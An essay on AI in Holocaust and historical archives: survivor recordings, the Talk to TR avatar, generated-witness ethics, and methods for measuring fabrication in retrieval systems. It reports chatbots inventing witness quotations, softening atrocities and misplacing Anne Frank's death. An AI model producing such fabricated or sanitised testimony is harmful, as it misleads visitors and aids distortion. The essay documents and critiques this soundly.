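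Names caused some of the trouble. Google's speech recognition turned "Where is Lodz" into "where is lunch", and Majdanek into "my dannic". A program trained on the project's own questions got both names right, but transcribed "favorite restaurant" as "favorite rest shot". These results are more than ten years old, and newer speech recognition should do better.

David Traum, who worked on the language software, explains in March of the Living's *The virtual Holocaust survivor* that every word comes from Gutter but the technology selects which recording to play. He admits that Gutter may sometimes seem to be answering a somewhat different question. This can mislead visitors. Suppose a visitor asks a survivor whether anyone helped her in the camp, and the program plays a clip about a neighbour who helped her after the war. The clip is genuine, but the visitor could wrongly conclude that the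 neighbour helped her in the camp.

A museum can lower this risk by having a guide relay the questions. When someone in an audience asked, "Are there any other surviving members of your family?", the guide reworded it as "Did any members of your family survive?", and the system found the right clip. The museum can also show the question the clip originally answered, so that visitors can notice a mismatch.

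*Time-Offset Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor* (Artstein, Traum and colleagues, 2014) describes the first prototype, which used computer-generated frames to blend one clip into the next. The later version fades between clips instead, so viewers can see where an answer ends, and keeps the long pauses in which Gutter gathers his thoughts.

Even so, replay changes the testimony, because visitors decide its order. For *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (2025), Gamber spent more than fifteen hours questioning the recording of Renée Firestone, an Auschwitz survivor. Gamber began with the camps and had to ask several questions to learn what had happened to each relative. A survivor telling her own story would probably have started with the family. Gamber also watched twenty other visitors, who felt freer to ask sensitive questions than they would have with Firestone in the room.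 That freedom may help a shy student, but it also removes some of the courtesy people owe a witness.

The method is also expensive. The first studio set-up cost 2.5 million dollars, according to Gamber, and the interviews were hard on the survivors. Aaron Elster sat still under bright lights for a week in the same clothes. More than a dozen museums now use the recordings, and USC Libraries' *Voices of Survival Platform Launched with Illinois Holocaust Museum* describes a website where anyone can question recordings of four Holocaust survivors and a survivor of the genocide in Rwanda. But nobody can film new answers from the tens of thousands of survivors who gave ordinary interviews and have since died.

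### What a silence means

Masha Pearl runs The Blue Card, a charity for Holocaust survivors that helped develop an interactive recording of the survivor Sonia Warshawski. In June 2026 she defended replay in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is preserving Holocaust survivor stories. But should it be trusted?*. If Warshawski never said something, the system doesn't answer, and Pearl writes that this silence "is not a limitation". Survivors decide what to tell and what to withhold, so a system that generates the missing answer overrides their choice.

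Pearl is right about gaps that the witness left on purpose. But a system can also fail to answer because its speech recognition got the question wrong or because it didn't find the clip. In the test of Gutter's system, every failure to answer was of this kind, since he had recorded a suitable answer to all 400 questions. A visitor who hears him say "I am afraid I won't be able to answer" may conclude that he didn't know or didn't want to talk about it.

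The system's response to repeated failures makes this harder to notice. Gutter first asks the visitor to repeat the question, then says he doesn't know, then that he can't answer. After a fourth failure he suggests another topic, and after a fifth he starts a story he chooses himself. This keeps the conversation going, as a polite person might, but it also makes a technical fault look like the witness's decision. Displaying the question as the software transcribed it, with a notice that it found no matching recording, would be more honest, though less lifelike.

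### Quotation, paraphrase and the missing braid

An archive with thousands of old interviews can quote them without filming anything new. Software can check the quotations mechanically by comparing each quoted sentence with the stored transcript and rejecting any that differ. This check can't detect a transcription error or a correction the witness made later in the interview, so the reader still needs a link to the recording.

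Many questions can't be answered with a quotation. No single document gives the number of people killed at Auschwitz, for example, and a visitor who wants to understand the deportations from Hungary needs more than five excerpts. For these questions the model has to paraphrase, and a small change of wording can make hearsay read like an eyewitness account.

In Lee and colleagues, Todd Presner's AI and Cultural Heritage Lab at the University of California, Los Angeles reports that language models, even when they get the facts right, unpredictably leave out critical information and avoid politically charged words. It also reports that the models tend to turn atrocities into stories of redemption with a moral at the end. The lab lists typical phrases, such as "humanity's darkest chapter" and "beacon of hope". It calls the result "Holocaust vibe", an account that feels right to the reader because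 it resembles many others.

The lab's essay is about language models in general, so it doesn't measure how much of this remains when a model answers from an archive. Citations are unlikely to remove it, because readers can use them to check the sentences in the answer but not to find what the model left out.

Gutter's account of his twin sister, Sabina, shows how this could happen. In the transcript that Artstein and colleagues printed, he says she was murdered in Majdanek. He last saw her running to their mother, and when he thinks of her now he can picture her long blonde braid "and nothing else". A model might summarise this as "Gutter lost his twin sister at Majdanek, but he still remembers her blonde braid." The recording supports each fact, but "lost" has replaced "murdered", and "but he still remembers" makes the braid a consolation, when Gutter was describing how little of her he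 could still picture.

Telling the system to avoid hopeful language would be too crude, because Gutter himself says that he tells his story to improve humanity, "drop by drop", like water wearing down a stone. An answer about why he testifies should include that hope and attribute it to him. The system should leave out lessons that nobody in the sources drew, keep the witness's verbs, and quote directly when a passage describes a death or an injury. Reviewers also need to compare some answers with the full passages to find what is missing, because checking each citation separately won't reveal omissions.

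### Talk to TR

The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library goes much further than paraphrase in Talk to TR, an exhibit where a life-size Roosevelt on a wall of LED screens answers visitors in the first person. His synthetic voice is based on an actor's recordings. Wang and colleagues report that the exhibit received close to 5,000 visitors in its first two weeks, in July 2026. They built it for people who would never search an archive but might ask someone standing in front of them a question.

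Visitors often ask about things that Roosevelt, who died in 1919, never knew, and the system answers through historical parallels. When someone asks what he thinks of social media, a model first looks for a related theme from his lifetime, in this case reaching the public directly. It then picks one of 108 prepared stories, writes a search query for the archive, and notes how the story relates to the question. Another model receives all this, along with the letters and book excerpts the search found, and writes the reply.

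In Wang and colleagues' example, Roosevelt answers that newspapers were his "bully pulpit" and that he learned to bypass the party bosses and speak directly to the people. He adds that a citizen with a just cause and the means to spread it can rouse the whole country.

Wang and colleagues write that this method lets the Roosevelt avatar discuss present-day topics "without inventing facts". The sources do support part of the answer, since they show Roosevelt bypassing the party bosses to appeal to the public. Another part is slightly wrong, because the avatar uses "bully pulpit" to mean the newspapers, while the paper's own summary of the retrieved evidence uses it to mean the presidency.

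The reply is grounded in what Roosevelt did about the press, but the view of social media it gives him is fabricated. The model chose a flattering parallel, and it could have chosen a different one. In 1906 Roosevelt gave a famous speech against journalists who cared only for filth, comparing them to the man with the muck-rake in *The Pilgrim's Progress*. With that speech as the parallel, the avatar might have condemned social media, and its answer would have been just as well grounded. The same archive can support opposite answers, so it doesn't determine which one the avatar gives.

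The paper partly concedes this, acknowledging that even an analogy based on sources "remains a novel utterance" that Roosevelt never spoke. The exhibit also has notices that AI generates the replies, but a general notice doesn't show visitors which sentence came from a letter.

A narrator could draw the same parallel without inventing an opinion for Roosevelt: "Roosevelt left no opinion on social media. He used newspapers to bypass party leaders and reach voters directly, but he also attacked reporters who wrote only about scandal." Visitors would lose the drama of meeting Roosevelt, but they would still learn the history and could draw the comparison themselves.

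Nobody knows how often Talk to TR gets things wrong. Wang and colleagues measured its response time, which averaged 2.8 seconds after a visitor released the microphone button, but they report no controlled measure of how faithful its answers are to the record or how often they mention something from after Roosevelt's death. Measuring either would require people to compare a large set of answers with the sources.

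The design also favours speech over caution. A model decides during the conversation whether an answer needs a search, and the team acknowledges that it sometimes skips one it should have made. Another model reviews Roosevelt's words as he speaks, but by default it doesn't intervene. The team adopted the rule that no safety check may make him fall silent, partly because an early filter had ended a session after finding the word "kill" in "killer view". That error was worth fixing, but the rule is the opposite of the one in *Dimensions in Testimony*, where the system declines to answer if its confidence is too low.

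### The debate over generated witnesses

A false opinion about social media does little harm to a president whose real opinions are well documented. Generated speech is much more controversial when the speaker is a victim of genocide. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) examines whether a museum could ever justify an AI survivor that answers questions the real survivor never answered. In Jewish folklore, a dybbuk is the spirit of a dead person that possesses a living person and speaks through them, whereas an AI survivor would let living people speak through a dead one.

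The paper applies five conditions that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed for digital copies of people. The person must have consented, the copy must do some good, users must know what it is, its makers must limit the risks, and the situation must not require the real person. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think an AI survivor could meet most of these. They find consent and limiting the risks much harder, because nobody can predict what a generative model will say, and it is unclear whether anyone can give informed consent to unpredictable words.

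Kozlovski and Makhortykh's best argument for generating new testimony concerns survivors who died too early for interactive video. Projects like *Dimensions in Testimony* mostly feature people who were children or teenagers during the war. Older survivors such as Primo Levi left books, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that AI could present their voices in a more engaging form. The gap is real, but a museum could fill it without generating new sentences, by having an actor read Levi's own words and letting software choose the passage.

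Existing chatbots show what can go wrong. One that played Heinrich Himmler expressed regret and claimed that his actions had gone "much further than I intended". A school chatbot that played Anne Frank avoided blaming the Nazis for her death and suggested learning from the past instead. Berendsen's *How TikTok Is Distorting the Memory of the Holocaust* describes a video in which an AI-generated Anne tells viewers that she was murdered in Auschwitz. The real Anne Frank died in Bergen-Belsen, most likely of typhus. Better retrieval would correct the name of the camp, but the account would still be invented, because she could not have left a recollection of her own death.

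Generated answers can also misrepresent survivors with unusual views. Eva Kor survived Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz and later declared, "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis." Other survivors objected strongly. A model that leans towards typical testimony could make Kor sound angrier and less forgiving than she did, while one tuned to her best-known statement could present forgiveness as her only view. If a visitor asked about the genocide in Rwanda, a generated Kor might forgive the killers there, although the real Kor spoke only for herself.

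Kozlovski and Makhortykh propose that an AI survivor use "I" for direct quotations and introduce everything else with a disclaimer. Their sample begins "Although I did not work as a Sonderkommando", referring to the prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the crematoria, and then cites another witness. But the disclaimer is itself a first-person sentence that Kor never spoke. They also mention a stricter option, in which the system refers to her in the third person. They worry that this would make the experience less immersive, and it probably would, but only this option lets a listener always tell Kor's words from the machine's.

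In Germany this became a political argument in 2026, after the Social Democratic Party (SPD) presented an AI version of Jeanette Wolff, a concentration camp survivor who had sat in parliament for the party. In *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, an essay in the weekly *Die Zeit*, Ginsburg (2026) attacks the project as a sacrilege and contrasts the real Wolff, a woman full of contradictions, with a clone that recites fashionable phrases. This is close to the complaint of Presner's group, though Ginsburg does not systematically compare Wolff's speeches with the avatar's.

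Another difficulty is that the avatar's introduction has Wolff make a claim about years she did not live to see. She says that she is the only female concentration camp survivor ever to have entered the Bundestag, but Wolff died in 1976, and to a viewer in 2026 the claim also covers the fifty years since. She can't be a witness to those years, though a narrator could make the same claim and cite a source.

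A generative system writes its lines after the visitor has asked, so historians can't check them before the exhibit opens, as they can with an actor's fixed script. Defenders of such systems can point out that museums have always used actors. From 2005 to 2007, visitors to an exhibit in Philadelphia questioned a filmed actor who played Benjamin Franklin, and presumably nobody mistook the script for Franklin's testimony. In Jmore's *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?*, Yfat Barak-Cheney of the World Jewish Congress says that AI opens many doors but is also "a convenient tool for Holocaust distortion".

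Kozlovski and Makhortykh note that consent matters less as time passes, since nobody would ask for Julius Caesar's. That partly explains why people react differently to Roosevelt and to Wolff. An archive shouldn't generate first-person speech for survivors whose children are alive and whose testimony deniers still attack. It can offer the recordings and use a narrator for everything the witness didn't say.

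### Attribution, disagreement and abstention

An archive can turn most of this into instructions for the model and checks on its output:

- Name the person behind each statement, and make clear whether they saw the event, heard about it or worked it out later.
- Use "I" only inside a quotation or a recording.
- Match each claim to a source that can carry it, such as research for a total and testimony for an experience.
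- When scholars disagree, begin with what they agree on, then name who holds each view and give their reason.
- Do not present denial as one side of a debate. If a user raises a denier's argument, explain what is wrong with it.
- If the sources answer only part of a question, answer that part and identify the rest as unanswered.
- When abstaining, describe what the system searched, and never use the closest match as a substitute.

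Models don't always follow such instructions, so software should also block an answer that cites no passage or contains a quotation it can't find in the collection.

### Three model answers

The following answers are for an imagined archive that holds the works they mention. On a screen, each source would link to the page or the moment in the recording.

A student asks whether the Holocaust really happened. This is denied history, and the answer should be direct:

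> Yes. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. The historian Franciszek Piper used deportation records from across Europe to calculate that about 1.1 million people died at Auschwitz, around one million of them Jews. In 1943 an SS statistician reported a total of about 1.87 million "evacuations" of Jews, including "special treatment", an SS term for killing. Pinchas Gutter, whom the Germans deported to Majdanek with his family, says his parents and twin sister "were murdered the same day". After the war he found four cousins alive out of more than 150 relatives.

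The first word answers the question, so the student doesn't have to infer the answer from a range of opinions. The evidence comes from three independent sources, a historian, the perpetrators and a survivor. The answer uses Gutter's words only for what happened to his family and takes the totals from records. It leaves out the old figure of four million for Auschwitz because the student didn't ask about it, and rebutting it could introduce a denier's argument to someone who had never heard it. It also doesn't scold the student for asking, and it ends with four cousins rather than a lesson about tolerance.

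Another user asks when the Nazi leadership decided to murder all the Jews of Europe. Historians do disagree about this:

Historians agree that the Nazi leadership set out to murder the Jews of Europe, but disagree about when it decided to. No written order from Hitler survives, so historians rely on speeches, meetings and the course of the killings. Christopher Browning places the decision in the autumn of 1941, when German leaders expected to defeat the Soviet Union. Christian Gerlach argues for December 1941, just after Germany declared war on the United States. Peter Longerich sees a series of steps that continued into 1942 rather than a single decision. By the end of 1941, the Germans had already shot hundreds of thousands of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union.

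The opening sentence makes clear that the dispute is about the date, not whether the murder happened. An answer that gave only Browning's date would have a good source but overstate the certainty. One that reported that "some historians say 1941 and others 1942" would leave out who holds each view and why. The last sentence makes clear that the killing didn't begin only after the decision. If the archive held only Browning's book, the system should attribute the view to him and add that the collection doesn't include the others.

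The third user asks what Setsuko S. wrote in her diary about Saipan. In this case the archive doesn't hold the diary, and its closest match is the diary of a soldier who fought there:

> The search found no diary by Setsuko S. in the English translations of 300 wartime diaries, under her name or under "Saipan", so this collection can't show what she wrote about the island. The closest result is a soldier's diary from Saipan, which doesn't mention her. Few Japanese schoolchildren's diaries have been translated, so hers may exist elsewhere. If you know her full name in Japanese, an archivist can check the catalogue of untranslated material.

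The system can't know whether the diary exists, so the answer says only that the search didn't find it. It lists the search terms so that the user can notice a wrong spelling. It mentions the soldier because his diary might interest someone studying Saipan, but it doesn't attribute his experiences to Setsuko. The offer of an archivist's help is useful only if the archive has staff to answer the email.

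## Measuring how much fabrication remains

To find out how often an archive's AI system follows even careful instructions, staff have to ask it a few hundred questions and check each claim in its answers. A single accuracy figure summarizes the results poorly because answers can go wrong in several unrelated ways, each with a different remedy.

*Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a failed answer about the killing centre at Chełmno, along with the two sentences the model had selected as evidence. One put the number of deaths at 150,000 to 300,000. The other gave estimates of 450,000 to 500,000 for "how many were actually there", without naming a place. The model combined the two ranges and answered that between 150,000 and 500,000 people died at Chełmno.

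Software that looked for each number in the sources would have passed this answer, because both numbers appear there. The answer scored 0.83 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, but zero on a measure of accuracy and zero from an AI judge. A score of 83% therefore means little without an explanation of what it measures.

### Five things to count

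| Question | Measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search find the evidence? | Share of the relevant passages that reach the model | The model gets the soldier's diary but not Setsuko's |
| Does the source support each claim? | Supported claims divided by all claims | The merged death toll for Chełmno |
| Is the claim true? | Share of claims that agree with the best research | Four million deaths at Auschwitz, correctly cited to the Soviet report |
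| Does the reference exist? | Share of references that staff can find | An article in the *Journal of International Relief* |
| Does the system abstain when it should? | Share of unanswerable questions it declines, and of answerable ones | A confident answer about a diary the archive doesn't hold |

Researchers often call the second measure faithfulness. Mudet and Bakkali (2025), in *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Robust Multilingual Document Question Answering*, calculate it by splitting an answer into claims and checking each against the retrieved passages.

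The measured rate of fabrication depends on how checkers split an answer into claims. One checker might count two claims in the sentence "The Germans deported Pinchas Gutter to Majdanek with his family, and murdered his parents and twin sister the same day": the deportation and the murders. Another might count six by also counting the place, the family's presence, the parents, the sister and the day separately. If only the place were wrong, the first checker would report that half the claims were unsupported, and the second would report one in six. Checkers need written rules with examples, and two systems can be compared only if checkers apply the same rules to both.

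A claim can also be true but unsupported, for instance when a model reproduces the right date from its training data but cites a passage that doesn't contain it. An archive should still count this as a failure, because a reader who follows the citation can't confirm the date.

The easiest thing to check is whether the references exist. A grounded system should do very well on this check because the program makes the links itself, so almost all of them will work. The Chełmno answer could have had two working links. A company can therefore truthfully promise that its tool never invents a citation, even though the tool may still misreport what the cited documents contain.

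### Evidence from dialogue, law and medicine

Much of the early confidence in retrieval comes from research on conversation. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Kurt Shuster and colleagues gave chatbots passages from Wikipedia and had people judge the replies. The replies contained far fewer invented facts than those of similar chatbots without the passages. Wang and colleagues rely on this finding for their talking Roosevelt. It is reasonable support for using retrieval, but Roosevelt's own answers still need to be tested.

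Law was a harder test, because lawyers ask difficult questions and check the citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) examined commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before they answer, and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann cite this result as a reason for caution in other specialised fields. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Their figure therefore doesn't separate these two kinds of error, and it measures the share of answers, not of individual claims.

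It is hard to tell whether an archive should expect to do better or worse than the legal tools. Those tools used older models than those available now, but their makers had advantages that few archives have, such as clean modern text and cases that professional editors had already indexed.

According to Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, the largest expert evaluation of medical retrieval (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that standard systems often made answers worse. Experts judged only 22% of the retrieved passages relevant. A review of 70 healthcare studies found only marginal gains from basic retrieval systems.

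In *Sufficient Context*, Hailey Joren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer a question. They report that Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, answered about 10% of questions wrongly when it had no passages and about 66% wrongly when it had insufficient ones. They suggest that extra text makes a model more confident, so it abstains less often.

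Adding retrieval could reduce fabrication on questions an archive's collection answers but increase it on questions the collection doesn't answer. A test that includes only answerable questions would show only the improvement. This matters for archives because their collections have so many gaps.

### Tests on historical collections

The largest reported gains are for the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the Korean court's record of 472 years. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Accurate and Contextual Historical Analysis* (Lee, Ali and Hwang, 2025) reports that its system scored about 23 to 50 points higher on a 100-point scale than GPT-4o and an OpenAI assistant. These quality scores can't be converted into a rate of fabrication, because a system could gain 30 points by adding correct detail while inventing just as much as before. The Annals are also the court's own account, so an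 answer that matches them perfectly may repeat the court's version of a rebellion.

French parliamentary debates provide a stricter test of search. For *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, Pellet, Puren and Perez (2026) worked with a historian to build 1,782 questions, many of which require combining debates with newspaper reports. In early results on this material, Bian and colleagues report that ordinary embedding search put only 14.3% of the relevant documents in its top three when a question required both newspapers.

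Their own system, TRACE, had 85.6% of the relevant documents in its top ten. But it accepted an average of seven documents per question, and only 39.3% of these were on the reference list. Some of the rest may be useful documents that the list omits. Even so, a model using the accepted documents to write an answer would have to choose carefully among them.

Neither figure measures fabrication, because TRACE returns sources and doesn't write answers. Bian and colleagues chose this design because, they argue, tests of final answers can't show whether an answer came from the evidence retrieved or from the model's memory. For example, a model that had learned in training that President Grévy resigned in December 1887 would get full marks for saying so even if the search had found nothing.

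Yu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *WeatherArchive*, tested both search and answers. Their collection has 1,035,862 short segments from newspapers in southern Quebec, with articles from 1880 to 1899 and from 1995 to 2014. Experts approved 335 segments about storms, floods and similar events, and GPT-4o wrote a question from each one. The researchers then measured how often a search found the segment the question came from:

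| Search method | In the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.5% | 67.8% |
| Best embedding search | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| Keyword search with reranking | 63.9% | 76.1% |

The model that wrote the answers received only the top three segments, so even with the best search it would have lacked the intended segment for 36% of the questions. The real shortfall may be smaller, because two newspapers often report the same storm and the test accepts only one segment as correct. But a question written from a segment probably borrows some of its words, which makes that segment easier to find than it would be with a question from the public.

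Retrieved segments improved the answers on every measure used. The researchers expected models to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence was insufficient, but their main results don't separately show how often models did so, so it is unclear how the models handled the missing 36%.

In another part of the test, 14 models had to classify how a community had suffered from an event and recovered. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, averaging 70.3%, while the average across models was 47.0%. The models did reasonably well when an article described the damage directly, but had more trouble when they had to infer how damage in one place or service affected others. An archive that tests models only on names and dates will miss this kind of error.

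### Separating bad search from bad writing

Of these tests, the Taiwanese one comes closest to measuring a rate of fabrication. Lin and colleagues had an AI judge count the correct facts in each of GPT-4o's answers that came from passages history students had marked as relevant, along with any other relevant facts from the retrieved material. The judge also counted statements that were invented, irrelevant or no help in answering the question. The researchers then repeated the test with the right passages supplied directly, as if the search had been perfect.

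The first three columns of numbers are their averages per answer. The last divides the third of these by the sum of all three.

| Test | Facts from the right passages | Other relevant facts | Invented or irrelevant statements | Share invented or irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch diaries, ordinary search | 2.98 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 14% |
| Dutch diaries, right passages supplied | 4.41 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 5% |
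| Council gazette, ordinary search | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Council gazette, search with content metadata | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 9% |
| Council gazette, right passages supplied | 3.70 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2% |

For the diaries, perfect search would remove about 60% of the bad statements. The others appeared even though GPT-4o was given the right passages, so they must arise when the model writes its answer. An archive can run the same comparison on its own system to decide whether to spend money on cataloguing or on a better model.

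The gazette results show why the share of bad statements matters as well as the count. When the researchers added content metadata, the share fell from 14% to 9%, because the answers contained nearly three times as many facts from the right passages. The number of bad statements per answer rose from 0.25 to 0.32, so an archive that tracked only the count would conclude that the cataloguers had made things worse.

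These shares are approximate. The judge was another AI model, and its third category includes true statements that were off topic. The judge also gave no credit for facts from the right passage if the search had missed that passage, so the shares for ordinary search are slightly too high.

Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to leave out violence, which would be worrying for archives of atrocities. In one of their examples, GPT-4o made an error in answering a question about Taccaran, a local headman in Taiwan, even though the first passage it received mentioned him. The passage records that on 7 July 1633 the Dutch council in Taiwan resolved to attack Chinese ships and burn them, and that a clergyman should use gentle persuasion to keep Taccaran from sailing to Japan. One example can't establish this tendency, but an archive can test for it with questions whose sources describe killings.

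Retrieval can also fail because the collection is unsuitable. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) used questions based on the Chinese imperial examinations and found that retrieval did worse than expected. The searchable collections had very little good material on ancient history, so the model received noisy or insufficient fragments. Together with the medical results, this suggests that the quality of the material a model receives matters more than whether the system uses retrieval.

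None of these historical tests includes a model released in late 2026. Current models probably stay closer to the retrieved passages than GPT-4o did, but even a better model can't use a passage that the search didn't find. An archive therefore needs to test the model it intends to use on its own collection.

### The missing test on survivor testimony

No published controlled test appears to have measured how often a language model fabricates when it answers from survivor testimony. The test of Pinchas Gutter's recordings measured whether software chose a suitable clip and didn't involve a model that writes new sentences.

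*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer. It tested models on the culture of the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan, using a collection that included oral histories. Retrieval helped the models recall, understand and analyse information, but it didn't overcome their weakness on creative tasks, such as designing a media project about Hakka culture. The collection also included historical records and academic research, so the results don't show how well the models handled people's accounts of their own lives.

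Results from newspapers may not carry over to survivor testimony. A newspaper article usually identifies its subject in the first lines and ends within a page. A survivor may speak for hours, return to an event several times and correct an earlier statement, so each claim in an answer can match a passage of her testimony and still misrepresent what she said.

A test on testimony should therefore include cases where the obvious passage is misleading:

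- The witness first accuses Marek and later says it was his brother.
- She describes a shooting that her sister saw while she was in the cellar.
- The interviewer never asked about a subject, and a user asks why she avoided it.
- She says that her mother was murdered, and the model might soften this to "lost".

The people who check the answers have to watch the complete interviews, because with only a transcript excerpt they could miss the same correction as the model. If each interview lasts two and a half hours, a test based on 60 of them begins with 150 hours of watching. The time this takes may be one reason nobody seems to have published such a test. Institutions could share the work by agreeing on a common set of interviews and questions, with permission from the witnesses or their families.

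Witnesses who are alive and willing should also judge some of the answers. A historian can tell whether a paraphrase agrees with the recording, but the witness may notice that it gives the wrong impression of what she meant.

### What public chatbots said about atrocities in Ukraine

Makhortykh and colleagues audited what general chatbots, which don't answer from a curated collection, say about wartime atrocities in Ukraine. They collected the answers in September 2023 and published the results in 2026. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat 74 questions about killings of Jews, Poles and Ukrainians, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which gave 666 answers. Two people compared the answers with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts, and they agreed closely on the quarter that both coded.

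At best, about half the answers agreed fully with the baseline. Bard reached this level in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian no more than about 30% of its answers were accurate. Bing Chat was similarly weak in Ukrainian. ChatGPT varied less between languages and gave more partly correct answers. For instance, it said that 30,000 to 60,000 Jews were killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, when the established number is about 33,000.

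Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. In English, about 70% of Bard's and ChatGPT's answers to general questions about the Holocaust were accurate. Results were worse for less famous episodes, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. None of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians was fully correct.

More than half of Bard's answers contained inventions, from wrong dates to quotations from nonexistent witnesses. In one answer, Bard said that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera was arrested in July 1941 for refusing to fight the Soviet Union. Nobody had asked for fiction or tried to trick the chatbots. Bing Chat also gave poor results, even though it could already search the web.

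The audit used each question only once. With 74 questions, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the gap between 50% and 30% is probably real. The figures for particular atrocities are much less certain because they are based on far fewer questions.

These answers date from 2023, so 50% is not a reliable estimate of a current chatbot's accuracy. The unevenness seems more persistent. In *From Prosthetic Memory to Prosthetic Denial* (2025), Roberto Ulloa and colleagues tested five language models with deniers' claims about four atrocities, in English and one other language for each atrocity. The models were generally accurate on the Holocaust but less consistent, and more susceptible to deniers' arguments, on less widely documented cases such as the Cambodian genocide. This was a different test, so it doesn't show how much accuracy has improved since 2023.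 But an archive that tests its system only in English, on famous events, will probably overestimate the system's accuracy.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose an archive wants to know whether its new system is ready for the public. Staff write 300 questions that the collection can answer, based on what people have asked its reference desk. They include obscure places and every language the system will accept. The evaluation then has five steps:

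1. Put each question to the same model twice, once with retrieval and once without.
2. Split the answers into claims by written rules, and hide which version produced each answer.
3. Check whether the collection supports each claim and, for the grounded version, whether the cited passage does.
4. Have a historian check the supported claims against the best research.
5. Give at least a quarter of the claims to a second checker, and resolve disagreements before calculating any rates.

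In this invented example, each version makes 1,200 claims, or four per answer:

- Without retrieval: 240 unsupported claims, or 240 ÷ 1,200 = 20%
- With retrieval: 84 unsupported claims, or 84 ÷ 1,200 = 7%
- With retrieval, supported claims that repeat a source's error: 45, or 3.75%
- With retrieval, unreliable claims in total: 84 + 45 = 129, or 10.75%

Retrieval has removed almost two thirds of the unsupported claims. An archive that published only the 7% figure would still overstate the system's reliability, because its sources can be wrong. A better model might reduce the 84 unsupported claims, but it would repeat the 45 source errors until somebody corrected the metadata or added a warning to the source.

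The 129 claims aren't all false. Some of the 84 may be true facts that the model learned in training. To compare how often the two versions are wrong, the historian would also have to check the truth of every unsupported claim, including the 240 from the version without retrieval.

### How certain the 7% is

A different set of 300 questions would give a slightly different result. If every claim were independent, the usual 95% margin would be:

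1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,200) = 0.014, or about 1.4 percentage points

But claims in the same answer aren't independent. If the search returns the wrong diary, all four claims may be wrong. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which is 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation when every answer has the same number of claims. With four claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The 1,200 claims then contain about as much information as 750 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 1.8 points. The archive can report that between roughly 5% and 9% of claims are unsupported.

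That is precise enough to show that retrieval helped, but not that a rival system with 6% is better. Results for smaller groups of questions are even less precise. If 50 of the questions are in Ukrainian and their answers contain 200 claims, the margin is about 4.5 points around the same 7%, so an archive that cares about a particular language has to write more questions in it.

The rate also depends on whether the archive counts claims or answers. The 84 unsupported claims could make up the whole of 21 answers or appear one at a time in 84 answers, so between 7% and 28% of answers would contain at least one. The figure of 7% of claims therefore can't be compared with the 17% to 33% for legal tools, which is a share of answers. An archive should publish both figures, because visitors read answers. It should also list invented quotations and false accusations separately, since either does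 far more harm than a wrong weekday.

### Using an AI judge

Checking 1,200 claims by hand takes a long time, so many researchers have a language model do it. In *WeatherArchive*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts' final labels 82% of the time on a sample of 60 segments. More detailed instructions may not help much. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann cite research in which even highly specific scoring instructions brought models only about 4% closer to human judgements.

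A judge's small errors can badly distort a low rate. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones, which makes it right about 94% of the time. In the example, it would flag 67 of the 84 unsupported claims and 56 of the 1,116 supported ones. The archive would report 123 unsupported claims, or 10.3% instead of 7%, and nearly half of those claims would actually be supported.

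An archive can still use the judge to sort the claims. People should check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes, then use the sample to estimate how many errors it missed. The judge shouldn't be the model that wrote the answers, because that model may pass its own mistakes.

### One hundred questions without an answer

So far, the example includes only questions that the collection can answer, so the archive should add 100 that it can't. Some should be close to what the archive holds, such as a question about Setsuko's diary when the archive has only the soldier's. Others should contain a false assumption, such as a request for the date of a speech that nobody gave. Questions about subjects far outside the collection are too easy to be much use, although a few will reveal a system that never abstains.

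Published tests of whether models fabricate answers are often small. Mudet and Bakkali instructed their model to use a fixed sentence whenever the passages lacked the answer, and report that it correctly abstained, but only some of their 50 questions were unanswerable. They also designed the system for damaged historical newspapers but tested it on modern Wikipedia text, which is much cleaner. If 17 of the questions were unanswerable and the model declined them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. With 100 unanswerable questions and no failures, that upper limit would fall to about 3%.

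Suppose the archive's system declines 80 of the 100 unanswerable questions and answers the other 20. If those answers also contain four claims each, all unsupported, they add 80 unsupported claims to the earlier 84. The total is then 164 out of 1,280, or 12.8% instead of 7%. This figure depends on the share of unanswerable questions, which may not be a quarter among visitors' actual questions. The archive can estimate the real share from its reference desk's records and weight the results accordingly.

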